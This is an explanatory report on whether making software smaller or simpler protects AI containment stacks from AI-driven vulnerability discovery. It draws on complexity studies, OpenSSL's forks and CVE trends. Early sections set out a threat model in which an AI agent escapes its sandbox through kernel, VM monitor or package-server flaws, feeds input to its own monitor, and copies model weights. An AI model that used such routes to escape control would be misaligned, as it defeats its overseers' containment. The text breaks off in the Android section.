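# Can simpler software protect AI systems from automated vulnerability discovery?

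## The software around an AI system and the case for making it smaller

Simplifying software for security means making a program smaller, or limiting what outsiders can get it to do, so that attackers have fewer places to look for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's owners mean to forbid. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the program's maintainers do not yet know about it.

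AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software. This gives the companies that build them reason to worry, because they use ordinary software to run their models' code, store the models and monitor them. A capable model, or a thief using one, could find flaws in any of this software. One proposed answer is to make it so small and simple that few flaws remain.

### One coding task, layer by layer

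Suppose a company asks a new model to repair a web program that fails its tests. The model works as an agent, which means it issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues more, often without a person approving each step. Nobody can predict everything the resulting code will do, so the company runs it in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code inside it.

Many sandboxes are containers. A container shares the operating system kernel of its host, the computer it runs on. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and all other programs get memory, files and network connections through it. Code in a container sends its requests directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them may let the code escape.

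A virtual machine (VM) puts a stronger barrier between the agent's code and the host. It is a simulated computer, the guest, with its own kernel, and the agent's code interacts mostly with that kernel. But the guest needs a disk and a network card, which a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), has to simulate. Code that has taken over the guest can still attack the monitor. A microVM is a virtual machine whose monitor simulates only a few devices. Some developers also write their monitors in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some remain possible, because code that works directly with hardware has to bypass the language's safety rules.

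Halfway through the repair, the agent needs a library, a piece of ready-made code. The sandbox has no general internet access, but the company deliberately lets code inside it contact an outside package server that supplies common libraries. A server that sandboxed code is allowed to contact in this way is a permitted service. Such a server was central to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are stored outside the sandbox, and anyone who copies them has in effect stolen the model. The sandbox should have no connection to that storage, but code that escapes to the host can use any connection the host has. Monitoring software must process the agent's commands and their output to record them, so the agent can send input to the program that monitors it.

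The containment stack consists of the sandbox, the host beneath it, the services the sandbox may reach, the weight store and the monitoring software. Two measures of the stack are its attack surface and its trusted computing base. The attack surface is the set of functions and interfaces that an attacker can reach from a given position. Code in a container can reach most of the host kernel's functions unless someone has blocked them, while a stranger on the internet may reach none. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the guarantee "code in this sandbox cannot read the weights", it includes the processor, the host kernel and parts that the agent never touches, such as the program that boots the host.

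*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the boundary between an agent and its machine. The systems-security papers treat the model as an untrusted component and rely on the software around it for guarantees, so security depends on the quality of that software. Rashidi also confirmed four vulnerabilities, all since patched, in tools that agents use: one in runc, a program that starts containers, one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, and two in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants broke into the coding agents Codex and Cursor through ordinary use.

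Security flaws occur in configuration as well as in code. ShellSieve, an automated test in Rashidi's survey, checked 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which list the commands an agent may not run. It found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist is about as short and simple as a protection can be, so shortness alone does not make a protection secure.

### How agents look for flaws

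Automated vulnerability discovery means using software to find vulnerabilities. For years the best-known tool was the fuzzer, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. The newer method uses AI agents that read, run and test code.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a simple version of it. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and ask the agent, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It repeats this until it reports a flaw or concludes that there is none. To spread the search, the researchers first have the model score every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting, then assign a separate agent to each file, starting with the highest scores. A file that reads raw data from the internet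 or checks who a user is scores 5, while one that only defines constants scores 1. A final agent filters out reports of flaws too minor to matter.

The network company Cloudflare ran the same model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. Cloudflare's engineers therefore split the work into narrow tasks and ran about fifty agents at a time, with another agent trying to disprove each finding. A further stage, which the engineers consider the most important, checks whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw.

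The model in both cases was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, under a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had by then found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, among them OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues also had it write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

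In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic had shown its successes but not its rate of false alarms. The complaint was fair in April, but Anthropic has since published figures that partly answer it. The hope that a few firms could keep the ability to themselves now looks weaker. *Project Glasswing*, a post on Blake Crosley's website, relays a result that Anthropic had reported by September. On a test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, a model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

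### Found and fixed in 2026

The usual measure of vulnerabilities is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each recorded flaw a number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German news site. A second counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for all of 2025.

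Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in CVEs to searching with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) traces part of it to the clearing of backlogs and the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects. More organisations are also now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck's figure for that share has stayed near 1.4%. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, but its count has also risen, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story for The Record.

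Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. The record as of 2 November is below.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models flagged a crash or suspected flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
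| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are those among the 629 that have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 figure is the better count of fixes. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also took a jump in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not support that, since it defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

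Some of the gap consists of reports that don't describe real flaws. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without a check by an outside firm. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still waiting. But the firms upheld 94.2% of what they examined, and Anthropic has more confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Limited capacity for human review, and then for patching, delays fixes.

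Maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days to fix a serious flaw before making it public and 45 days for any other flaw, down from 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the deadlines are shorter because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

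Faster patching has limits. When Cloudflare's engineers let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. The engineers would rather design systems in which an attacker gains little from exploiting a flaw. One way to do this is defence in depth, which uses several independent protections so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. Simplification acts earlier, by removing code whose flaws someone would otherwise have to find, report and patch.

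### Three things called simplification

People use the word for three different changes. The differences are clear in the case of a virtual machine monitor whose simulated devices include a sound card that no coding agent needs.

The developers can delete the code that simulates the sound card, which removes it and any flaws in it for every user, in every configuration. Alternatively, the operator can switch the sound card off. This shrinks the attack surface just as much, because the agent can no longer reach the sound card, but the code is still there and a careless change of settings makes it reachable again. The developers can also move the simulation into a separate process with almost no rights. The sound card still works and still has its flaws, but it is no longer part of the trusted computing base, so an attacker who exploits a flaw gets control of a process that can do very little.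 The total amount of code may even grow, since the two processes need a way to communicate.

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language differs from all of these because it removes a class of errors but may not shorten the program.

### Four claims

The case for simplification comes down to four claims, and they can fail separately.

The simplest argument for smaller software is that less code holds fewer flaws. It relies on vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand or per million lines of code. A program with density *d* and *L* lines holds *d × L* vulnerabilities, so halving *L* halves them if *d* stays the same. But density varies within a program. Suppose a program has a million lines and 50 vulnerabilities, and its developers delete 400,000 lines that held only four of them. The program is now 40% shorter but has only 8% fewer vulnerabilities, and its density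 has risen from 50 per million lines to about 77. Any real figure also includes only the flaws people have found, so recorded density depends on how hard they looked as well as on how good the code is.

The attack surface argument is that fewer reachable functions give an attacker fewer openings. Cloudflare's tracing stage rests on the same idea, since a flaw does no harm while it stays out of reach. But an attacker does not need many openings, and the functions hardest to remove tend to be the ones Carlini and colleagues' model would score 5, because a service that takes data from outside has to read it. Removing functions can still help, because Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, and removing any of those flaws breaks the chain.

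A program may also be small enough to check completely. Even heavy testing is not a complete check. Anthropic reports that automated tools had run one faulty line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the error. The strongest check is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof covers only what the specification states, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Without a proof, defenders can still have AI agents read every line, which takes far less work for ten thousand lines than for ten million. Attackers benefit equally from the smaller size, so this search protects a system only if defenders find and fix the flaws before attackers find them.

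The last claim is that the benefit of simplifying one component is not undone elsewhere in the stack, which is harder to ensure in a containment stack than in a single program. A company can cut the simulated devices in its monitor to a handful and still run the monitor on a host kernel of many millions of lines. It can close the sandbox off from the internet and then, because agents need libraries, add a package server with flaws of its own. In each case one component is simpler, but the guarantee still depends on the others working. Evidence on this point is thin, partly because, as Rashidi found, researchers test isolation designs and access controls against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark.

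## Firefox and the Linux kernel: does complex code have more vulnerabilities?

Security experts often call complexity the enemy of security. They argue that complex code is hard to understand and test, so people make more mistakes in it and catch fewer of them. Researchers have checked this against the records of real programs, including the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, and found that vulnerable code tends to be longer and more complex than other code. But the link is weak, and it doesn't follow that simplifying the code would have prevented the vulnerabilities.

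### How researchers measure complexity

The simplest measure of a program's complexity is its number of lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. It equals the number of points where the code branches, plus 1. The five lines below limit how much of a file a program reads, unless the sender is trusted.

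```
if size > limit and not trusted:
    size = limit
while size > 0:
    size = size - read_up_to(size)
close_file()
```

The words `if`, `and` and `while` each create a fork, so the complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. The `and` counts because the computer skips the check for a trusted sender unless the file is too big. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues point out in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* that tools handle such details differently. A tool that ignored `and` would report 3.

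Code churn is how much developers change the code. Researchers measure it by counting either the changes to a file or the lines those changes affected.

### Predicting which files are vulnerable

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested 28 measures on Firefox and the Linux kernel. Shin and Meneely's technical report on the study lists 14 measures of complexity (including lines of code), three of churn and 11 of developer activity, such as the number of people who had changed a file. The Firefox data covered 34 releases over four years, each with more than 10,000 files and two million lines. The Linux data covered one release, the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, with 13,568 files and more than three million lines. The researchers called a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release,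 and neutral if nobody had found one. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project were vulnerable.

At least 24 of the 28 measures separated vulnerable from neutral files in both projects. In Firefox, for example, the typical vulnerable file was longer than the typical neutral one and had been changed more often and by more developers.

Differences between averages don't make the vulnerable files easy to pick out, because many neutral files are also long and complex. The researchers trained statistical models on earlier Firefox releases and tested them on later ones. For Linux, they trained on some of the files and tested on the rest. Models that used all three kinds of measure caught over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the neutral ones.

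Even with those rates, few of the files a model flags are vulnerable. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, of which 100 are vulnerable. A model that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 25% of the rest would flag 80 vulnerable files and 2,475 neutral ones, so only about 3% of the flagged files would be vulnerable. In the study, the figure was below 5%. The model flagged 2,640 files in one Firefox release, and Shin and colleagues estimated that one engineer inspecting a file a day would need more than seven years to check them all.

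Complexity alone was the worst predictor of vulnerable files. The target was to catch at least 70% of vulnerable files while falsely flagging no more than 25% of neutral ones. On Linux, the models that used only complexity missed this target in all 100 trials, while those that used churn or developer activity met it in more than half. On Firefox, the complexity models did better, but largely by flagging long files. The 22% to 34% of files they flagged held 74% to 85% of the code.

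The study also has figures from which one can work out whether complex files had more vulnerabilities per line. The researchers calculated how much reading a model saves an engineer, compared with choosing files at random to find the same share of the vulnerabilities:

saving = 1 − (share of lines flagged ÷ share of vulnerabilities in them)

With the complexity models on Firefox, the engineer read at most 7% less code than with random files, which means the flagged files had at most about 1.08 times as many known vulnerabilities per line as the browser as a whole. In the worst case the engineer had to read 3% more, a ratio of 0.97. So the complex files had more vulnerabilities mainly because they had more lines. The other models saved between 16% and 42% of the reading, so their flagged files had about 1.2 to 1.7 times the average density.

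This evidence gives some support to the idea that less code has fewer flaws, but much less to the idea that a simpler structure makes code of the same length safer. A file's history predicted vulnerabilities better than its complexity did. That is a reason to consider how often developers change a component of containment software, as well as its size. A short monitor that they revise every week may be riskier than you would expect from its length.

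### Other programs and other measures

Three years earlier, Shin and Williams (2008) had looked at individual functions, the named blocks that make up a program, in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. They tried nine measures of complexity, and the best had a correlation of 0.30 with vulnerabilities, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their prediction model rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed more than 79% of the vulnerable functions.

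Results for websites are even less consistent. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden followed fourteen popular PHP web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia. They counted flaws with a static analysis tool, which checks source code for errors without running it. The totals for all fourteen are below.

| Year | Lines of code | Flaws flagged | Flaws per thousand lines |
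|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 684,654 | 19,253 | 28.12 |
| 2007 | 782,870 | 17,404 | 22.23 |
| 2008 | 864,113 | 24,529 | 28.38 |
| 2009 | 980,029 | 24,707 | 25.21 |
| 2010 | 1,182,917 | 23,613 | 19.96 |

The density of flagged flaws fell by 29% over the four years, though not steadily. But the amount of code grew by 73%, so the applications ended with 23% more flagged flaws. Only four of the eight applications whose density fell had fewer flaws in total. An attacker benefits from each remaining flaw, however much sound code surrounds it, so falling density is not enough to make a growing program safer.

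Doyle and Walden also compared each application's density with its average cyclomatic complexity from week to week. The correlation ranged from 0.79 for phpWebSite to −0.84 for the webmail program SquirrelMail, where density was lower when the code was more complex. SquirrelMail's developers published secure coding guidance and a list of past vulnerabilities, and steadily fixed flaws as the program grew. Doyle and Walden's explanation is that teams that pay attention to security can make complex code safe. Five of the six applications with the most public security resources had a negative correlation, which is consistent with this explanation, although six is a small sample.

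Making it possible to leave code out of a program can make its source more complex. Developers often make a feature optional by putting its code behind an `#ifdef`, which includes the code in the finished program only if the user has chosen a certain option. The Linux kernel has about 14,000 such options. *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?* (Ferreira, Malik and colleagues, 2016) examined 233,903 kernel functions, including 1,170 that developers had changed to fix vulnerabilities. The vulnerable functions contained an average of 0.15 `#ifdef`s, about three times the average of 0.049 in the others. If the relation is causal, build options make the source harder for developers to get right, even though they remove code from an individual operator's kernel.

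Ferreira and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that fewer options controlled whether a vulnerable function was included in the kernel, 2.3 on average compared with 3.5 for other functions. Vulnerable functions were therefore probably present in more people's kernels. The researchers suspect that more flaws are found in widely used code because more people run and examine it. Prediction failed here too, because the models labelled functions as safe in 99% of cases.

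Larger and newer studies have not found a stronger link. *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues* (Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues, 2025) analysed technical debt, the accumulated result of poor design and hasty coding, in 414 popular Java projects. Projects in which more of the code had high debt scored slightly worse on security, with a correlation of −0.277. For single classes, the units into which Java code is divided, correlations with the number of security issues were higher and passed 0.45 for the most strongly correlated measures of complexity. But those were counts of issues per class, so longer classes had more room for them. The researchers used automated tools to assess both debt and security, and left the question of cause to later work.

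Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested whether language models detect anything in code that simple measures miss. They used 224,533 C and C++ functions, of which 6,062 were vulnerable. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of vulnerable functions that the method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A classifier using only 23 simple measures scored 20.3, the best language model 20.7 and random guessing 4.4. A classifier using just one measure reached more than 90% of the language models' score. So complexity gives some information about where flaws are, but a score of 20 out of 100 is poor. The language models, which included GPT-4o, judged one function at a time without running the code, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

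### Why the correlations don't show that simplifying works

Complexity rises with size, which makes their effects hard to separate. Landman and colleagues found that length accounted for 44% of the variation in cyclomatic complexity across 6.3 million C functions, and 40% across 17.6 million Java methods, the equivalent of functions. A single function's complexity could therefore add a good deal of information beyond its length. For whole programs it would add very little, since Landman and colleagues cite work from 2013 that found a correlation of nearly 1 between the two. Stavtsev and Bugayenko (2024), in *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class*, found a correlation of 0.79 between a Java class's total complexity and its number of methods. A file twenty times as long as another has far more chances to contain a flaw, even if every line is equally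 safe. A study that only sorts files into vulnerable and neutral will therefore find that the vulnerable files are more complex, whether or not complexity causes vulnerabilities.

A more serious problem is that the number of recorded flaws depends on how hard people have looked. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 Firefox vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to searches with Mythos Preview and other models. The choice of model also mattered. A search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in an earlier release, and one with Mythos Preview led to 271, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

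Some of these flaws were 15 to 20 years old, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*. The oldest were therefore in Firefox during the years that Shin and colleagues studied, and some of the files they counted as neutral may have been vulnerable. The researchers acknowledged that they could not account for undiscovered flaws, but thought that both programs had enough users for the record of known flaws to be adequate. That view was reasonable in 2011, but the flaws found in 2026 have weakened it.

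People probably missed flaws unevenly across the code, which could skew the comparison between simple and complex files. Reviewers may concentrate on code that looks complicated or important, which would make complex code seem worse than it is. Automated tools can have the opposite bias. *Measuring the Effect of Code Complexity on Static Analysis Results*, by Walden, Messer and Kuhl, tested a static analysis tool on 35 programs, each with a known flaw in the way it formatted text. The paper's text says the tool detected 22 of the flaws, although its breakdown by program size adds up to only 20. In that breakdown, the tool detected seven of nine flaws in programs under 5,000 lines, two of six in programs of 50,000 to 100,000 lines, and none of four in larger programs.

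The tool missed flaws because it had no rules for some unusual functions and a bug kept it from tracking others. Large projects use more of these functions, so it missed more flaws in those projects. Doyle and Walden used a later version of the same company's tool on their PHP applications, and they could have undercounted flaws in the more complex code for similar reasons. But the 35 flaws were all of one type and in code written in other languages, so the size of any undercount is unknown.

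AI agents may do better than older tools on complex code. But Anthropic's agents start with the files that a model ranks as most likely to contain flaws, so the flaws they find partly reflect that ranking.

Even with a perfect list of flaws, comparing different files would not show what happens when developers simplify one of them. For example, a developer could split the five lines of code from earlier into two functions, one with the first two lines and the other with the last three. The functions would have complexities of 3 and 2, compared with 4 for the original. Each function would be simpler, but the total complexity would rise to 5, and the program would do exactly what it did before, with any flaws still in it.

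Deleting code removes the flaws in it, but the average for complex files is a poor predictor of how many. Some files are complex because their job is difficult, such as reading web pages that anyone might have written. If the job itself causes the flaws, developers who still need it done will have to write replacement code, which will have flaws of its own. A proper test would compare the same program before and after simplification, with equally thorough searches of both versions. The histories of OpenSSL's forks and of Android come closer to this test, because their developers deliberately removed or replaced code.

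### How many flaws a smaller program would have

Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 0.1 serious flaws per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would have 100 serious flaws on average, and one of 10,000 lines would have 1. The recorded figure for the Red Hat kernel is close to this, at a little under 0.09 per thousand lines (258 known vulnerabilities in just over three million lines), though it includes vulnerabilities of all severities.

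If each line independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw, a 10,000-line program has one flaw on average, but the chance that it has none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In general, if programs have an average of *d* flaws per line, the probability that one with *L* lines has no flaws is about e^(−*dL*), where e is roughly 2.718. For a million lines at the same density, that probability is effectively zero.

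An attacker does not find every flaw, so the calculation should also account for the attacker's skill. The table compares a weak attacker, who has a 2% chance of finding any given flaw, with a strong one, who has a 50% chance. The last two columns give the probability that each attacker finds no flaws.

| Lines of code | Average flaws | Chance of no flaws | Weak attacker finds nothing | Strong attacker finds nothing |
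|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0 | 14% | about 0 |
| 500,000 | 50 | about 0 | 37% | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 98% | 61% |

Halving the million-line program is worthwhile against the weak attacker, whose chance of finding nothing rises from 14% to 37%. It makes almost no difference against the strong attacker, who needs only one flaw and for whom 25 are as useful as 50. A moderate cut in code size therefore helps less as automated discovery improves. A very large cut still helps, because it can reduce the expected number of flaws to about one or fewer.

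Real flaws are not independent, since a developer who misunderstands something may repeat the mistake. In the two PHP applications with the highest densities, work on translation added or removed thousands of flagged flaws within a week or two. For the same average number of flaws, clustering makes a program more likely to have none. If flaws always came in groups of five, the 10,000-line program would have about an 82% chance of having none, but otherwise it would have at least five.

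The assumption that density stays the same matters more. Among the PHP applications in 2006, density ranged from 2.1 to 202 flagged flaws per thousand lines. A program of 10,000 lines at the highest density would have about as many flagged flaws (2,020) as a program of a million lines at the lowest (2,100).

Cutting code is also rarely enough by itself to give high confidence that a program has no serious flaws. At 0.1 serious flaws per thousand lines, a program would have to shrink to about 500 lines to have a 95% chance of containing none, and few useful programs are that short. A 10,000-line program would have the same chance only if its developers reduced the density to one-twentieth of that, or about five serious flaws per million lines. They would have to prevent mistakes, or find and fix them before an attacker does.

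## OpenSSL's forks and Android: what happened when developers removed code or changed language

OpenSSL is a free library that many programs use to encrypt their internet connections. In April 2014 its developers announced and fixed Heartbleed, a vulnerability caused by a missing memory bounds check. It let attackers read servers' private memory, and up to 66% of all websites were vulnerable. Within about three months, two groups of programmers had released forks (separately developed copies) of OpenSSL with large parts of the code deleted.

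Both forks started from OpenSSL's code, so comparing them with it shows what the deletions achieved. Google, by contrast, kept adding code to Android but wrote more and more of the new code in a memory-safe language.

### What the forks deleted

OpenBSD's developers forked OpenSSL to make LibreSSL, and Google forked it to make BoringSSL. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) traced what happened to both. LibreSSL had to replace OpenSSL in existing programs, which limited what its developers could remove. They deleted code for unusual operating systems and compilers, along with some outdated ciphers and protocols, many of them from the 1990s. Google wanted a library only for its own use, so its developers deleted everything that Android and the Chromium browser didn't need, including ciphers such as Blowfish and Camellia, and reorganised much of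 the rest.

To measure the effect on security, the researchers took the 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL at the time of the split but were discovered only after both forks were released. They then checked each fork's records and source code to see whether it still had each flaw in July 2014. The densities below are calculated from their counts.

| | OpenSSL, April 2014 | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
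|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C and C++ deleted | – | about 60,000 (22%) | about 180,000 (67%) |
| Lines remaining | 269,179 | about 209,000 | about 89,000 |
| Vulnerabilities present | 59 | 44 | 35 |
| Vulnerabilities avoided | – | 15 (25%) | 24 (41%) |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

LibreSSL fits the simplest argument for smaller software, since deleting 22% of the code removed 25% of the vulnerabilities. BoringSSL fits it much less well. Its developers deleted two-thirds of the code but avoided only 41% of the vulnerabilities, so the vulnerability density of the remaining code rose by almost 80%. Blessing and colleagues call the relation between code removed and vulnerabilities removed linear, which is hard to justify from two forks with such different results.

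BoringSSL's result has two plausible explanations. Google's developers kept the code that sets up encrypted connections, which has to read data from strangers, and that code may really be more dangerous than an obsolete cipher. Or researchers may have searched that code harder. After Heartbleed, few people would have spent time on ciphers that hardly anyone used, so flaws in those would have stayed hidden.

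Either way, BoringSSL's 35 flaws still leave an attacker many chances. The weak attacker from the earlier calculation, with a 2% chance of finding any given flaw, would have had a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 59 in OpenSSL and a 51% chance of finding at least one of the 35 in BoringSSL. The strong attacker, with a 50% chance per flaw, would almost certainly have found at least one in each of the three libraries.

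Official vulnerability counts understate how many flaws affected the forks. From 2010 to 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues had to read code changes and mailing lists to discover that dozens of OpenSSL's flaws had also affected the forks.

### What AI found in OpenSSL

In August 2025 the security company AISLE began searching OpenSSL with an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. AISLE reported some flaws later that year and the rest in January 2026, when OpenSSL's developers published 12 vulnerabilities together. AISLE says its system found all 12. The company is promoting its own product, but OpenSSL's official list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, also credits AISLE's researchers, in at least one case jointly with a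 researcher from another firm. The flaws were in more than eight parts of the library, and some dated back to 1998. OpenSSL's developers rated one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low.

None of the 12 vulnerabilities affected BoringSSL, and its developers published a table that gives the reason for each one (BoringSSL, 2026). They did the same for another 18 that OpenSSL's developers disclosed in June, none of which affected BoringSSL either.

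| Why BoringSSL was not affected | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's developers added the flaw after the split | 8 | 11 |
| BoringSSL's developers deleted the faulty code in 2014 | 4 | 5 |
| BoringSSL's developers had already fixed or blocked the flaw | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

Nineteen of the 30 flaws did not exist in 2014, and BoringSSL avoided them mainly because its developers had not made the same additions. Its original deletions also helped, because three of January's eight newer flaws, including the only one rated high, were in parts of OpenSSL that BoringSSL had dropped. Deleting a feature therefore removes its existing flaws and prevents any that developers would have added while maintaining it.

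Adding code to OpenSSL has long been risky. Blessing and colleagues looked at four major releases from 2005 to 2015 and found between 0.77 and 1.76 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines added in each release. They also report a strong rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and vulnerabilities, but their published figures give 0.4, and four releases are too few to settle whether the two are correlated. The rate of about one vulnerability per thousand added lines doesn't depend on that correlation.

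The other 11 flaws were older than the split. Blessing and colleagues had found no flaws that old among those that came to light from 2017 onwards, so by 2021 it might have seemed that none were left. Nine of the 11 were in code that BoringSSL had deleted, compared with 24 of the 59 in the earlier count. This suggests that people had neglected the obsolete parts of OpenSSL, and that the earlier count understated the benefit of removing them. But 11 is a small number, and twelve years of searching may have left fewer flaws to find in the code that BoringSSL kept.

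One of the two flaws that BoringSSL's developers had dealt with themselves shows how code can be simplified without being deleted. The flaw was in the code that reads ASN.1, a format for certificates and similar data. The developers had considered this code especially risky from the start, so they wrote a simpler replacement and have been gradually moving the library over to it. The old code is still there, but in 2017 they limited the size of the input it would accept, which blocked the flaw nine years before OpenSSL's developers disclosed it.

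The tables show 30 flaws in OpenSSL and none in BoringSSL, but they cover only flaws that someone found in OpenSSL. BoringSSL's developers have written a good deal of new code since 2014, which could have other flaws. A fair comparison would need an equally thorough AI search of BoringSSL. It's also unclear whether LibreSSL shared any of the 30 flaws. It probably lacks most of the 19 newer ones, unless its developers copied the affected code. It is more likely to have the older ones, because its developers deleted only a third as much code as BoringSSL's did.

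### Deleting unused code automatically

The forks' developers chose by hand what to delete. Researchers have tried to automate this kind of removal, which they call debloating. A typical tool records which parts of a program run during normal use, then deletes the rest. This can remove code that people need only rarely. For example, if nobody has to recover a damaged file during the recording, the tool will delete the routine that does it.

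In *Less is More* (2019), Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis debloated PHP web applications and checked which known vulnerabilities disappeared. Blessing and colleagues report that this removed a significant share of the code but none of the three vulnerabilities related to cryptography. Three cases prove little, but the result makes sense because applications that encrypt passwords or connections do so in normal use. Debloating removes flaws in unused features, so it doesn't reduce what an attacker can exploit if they can reach only the features in use.

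Companies now use AI agents for the narrower job of deleting old feature flags, which are switches that let developers turn a new feature on for some users and off for others. Once developers have decided whether to keep the feature, the switch and the code for the rejected option serve no purpose, but they often stay in the program for years.

Uber has removed more than 16,000 such flags and over a million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). AI agents and a conventional code-editing tool make each change, a separate system checks it, and the team that owns the code reviews it. The food delivery company DoorDash, which has more than 60,000 flags, tried a similar system on 50 of them. InfoQ's *DoorDash Uses Multi Agent LLMs to Clean up 60,000 Feature Flags* (2026) reports that the agents produced usable changes for 45, at an average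 of $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per flag.

At those prices, cost is no longer much of a reason to keep dead code. The security benefit is harder to judge because neither company's published results cover vulnerabilities. Uber deleted an average of about 60 lines per flag, and much of that code was probably already switched off, so attackers could not normally reach it. BoringSSL's developers, by contrast, removed entire ciphers and protocols, some of which were still available to anyone who connected to a server running OpenSSL.

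### Android's change of language

Blessing and colleagues found that 37% of the vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries were memory errors, while only 27% involved cryptography. Switching to a memory-safe language can therefore prevent many vulnerabilities without removing any features.

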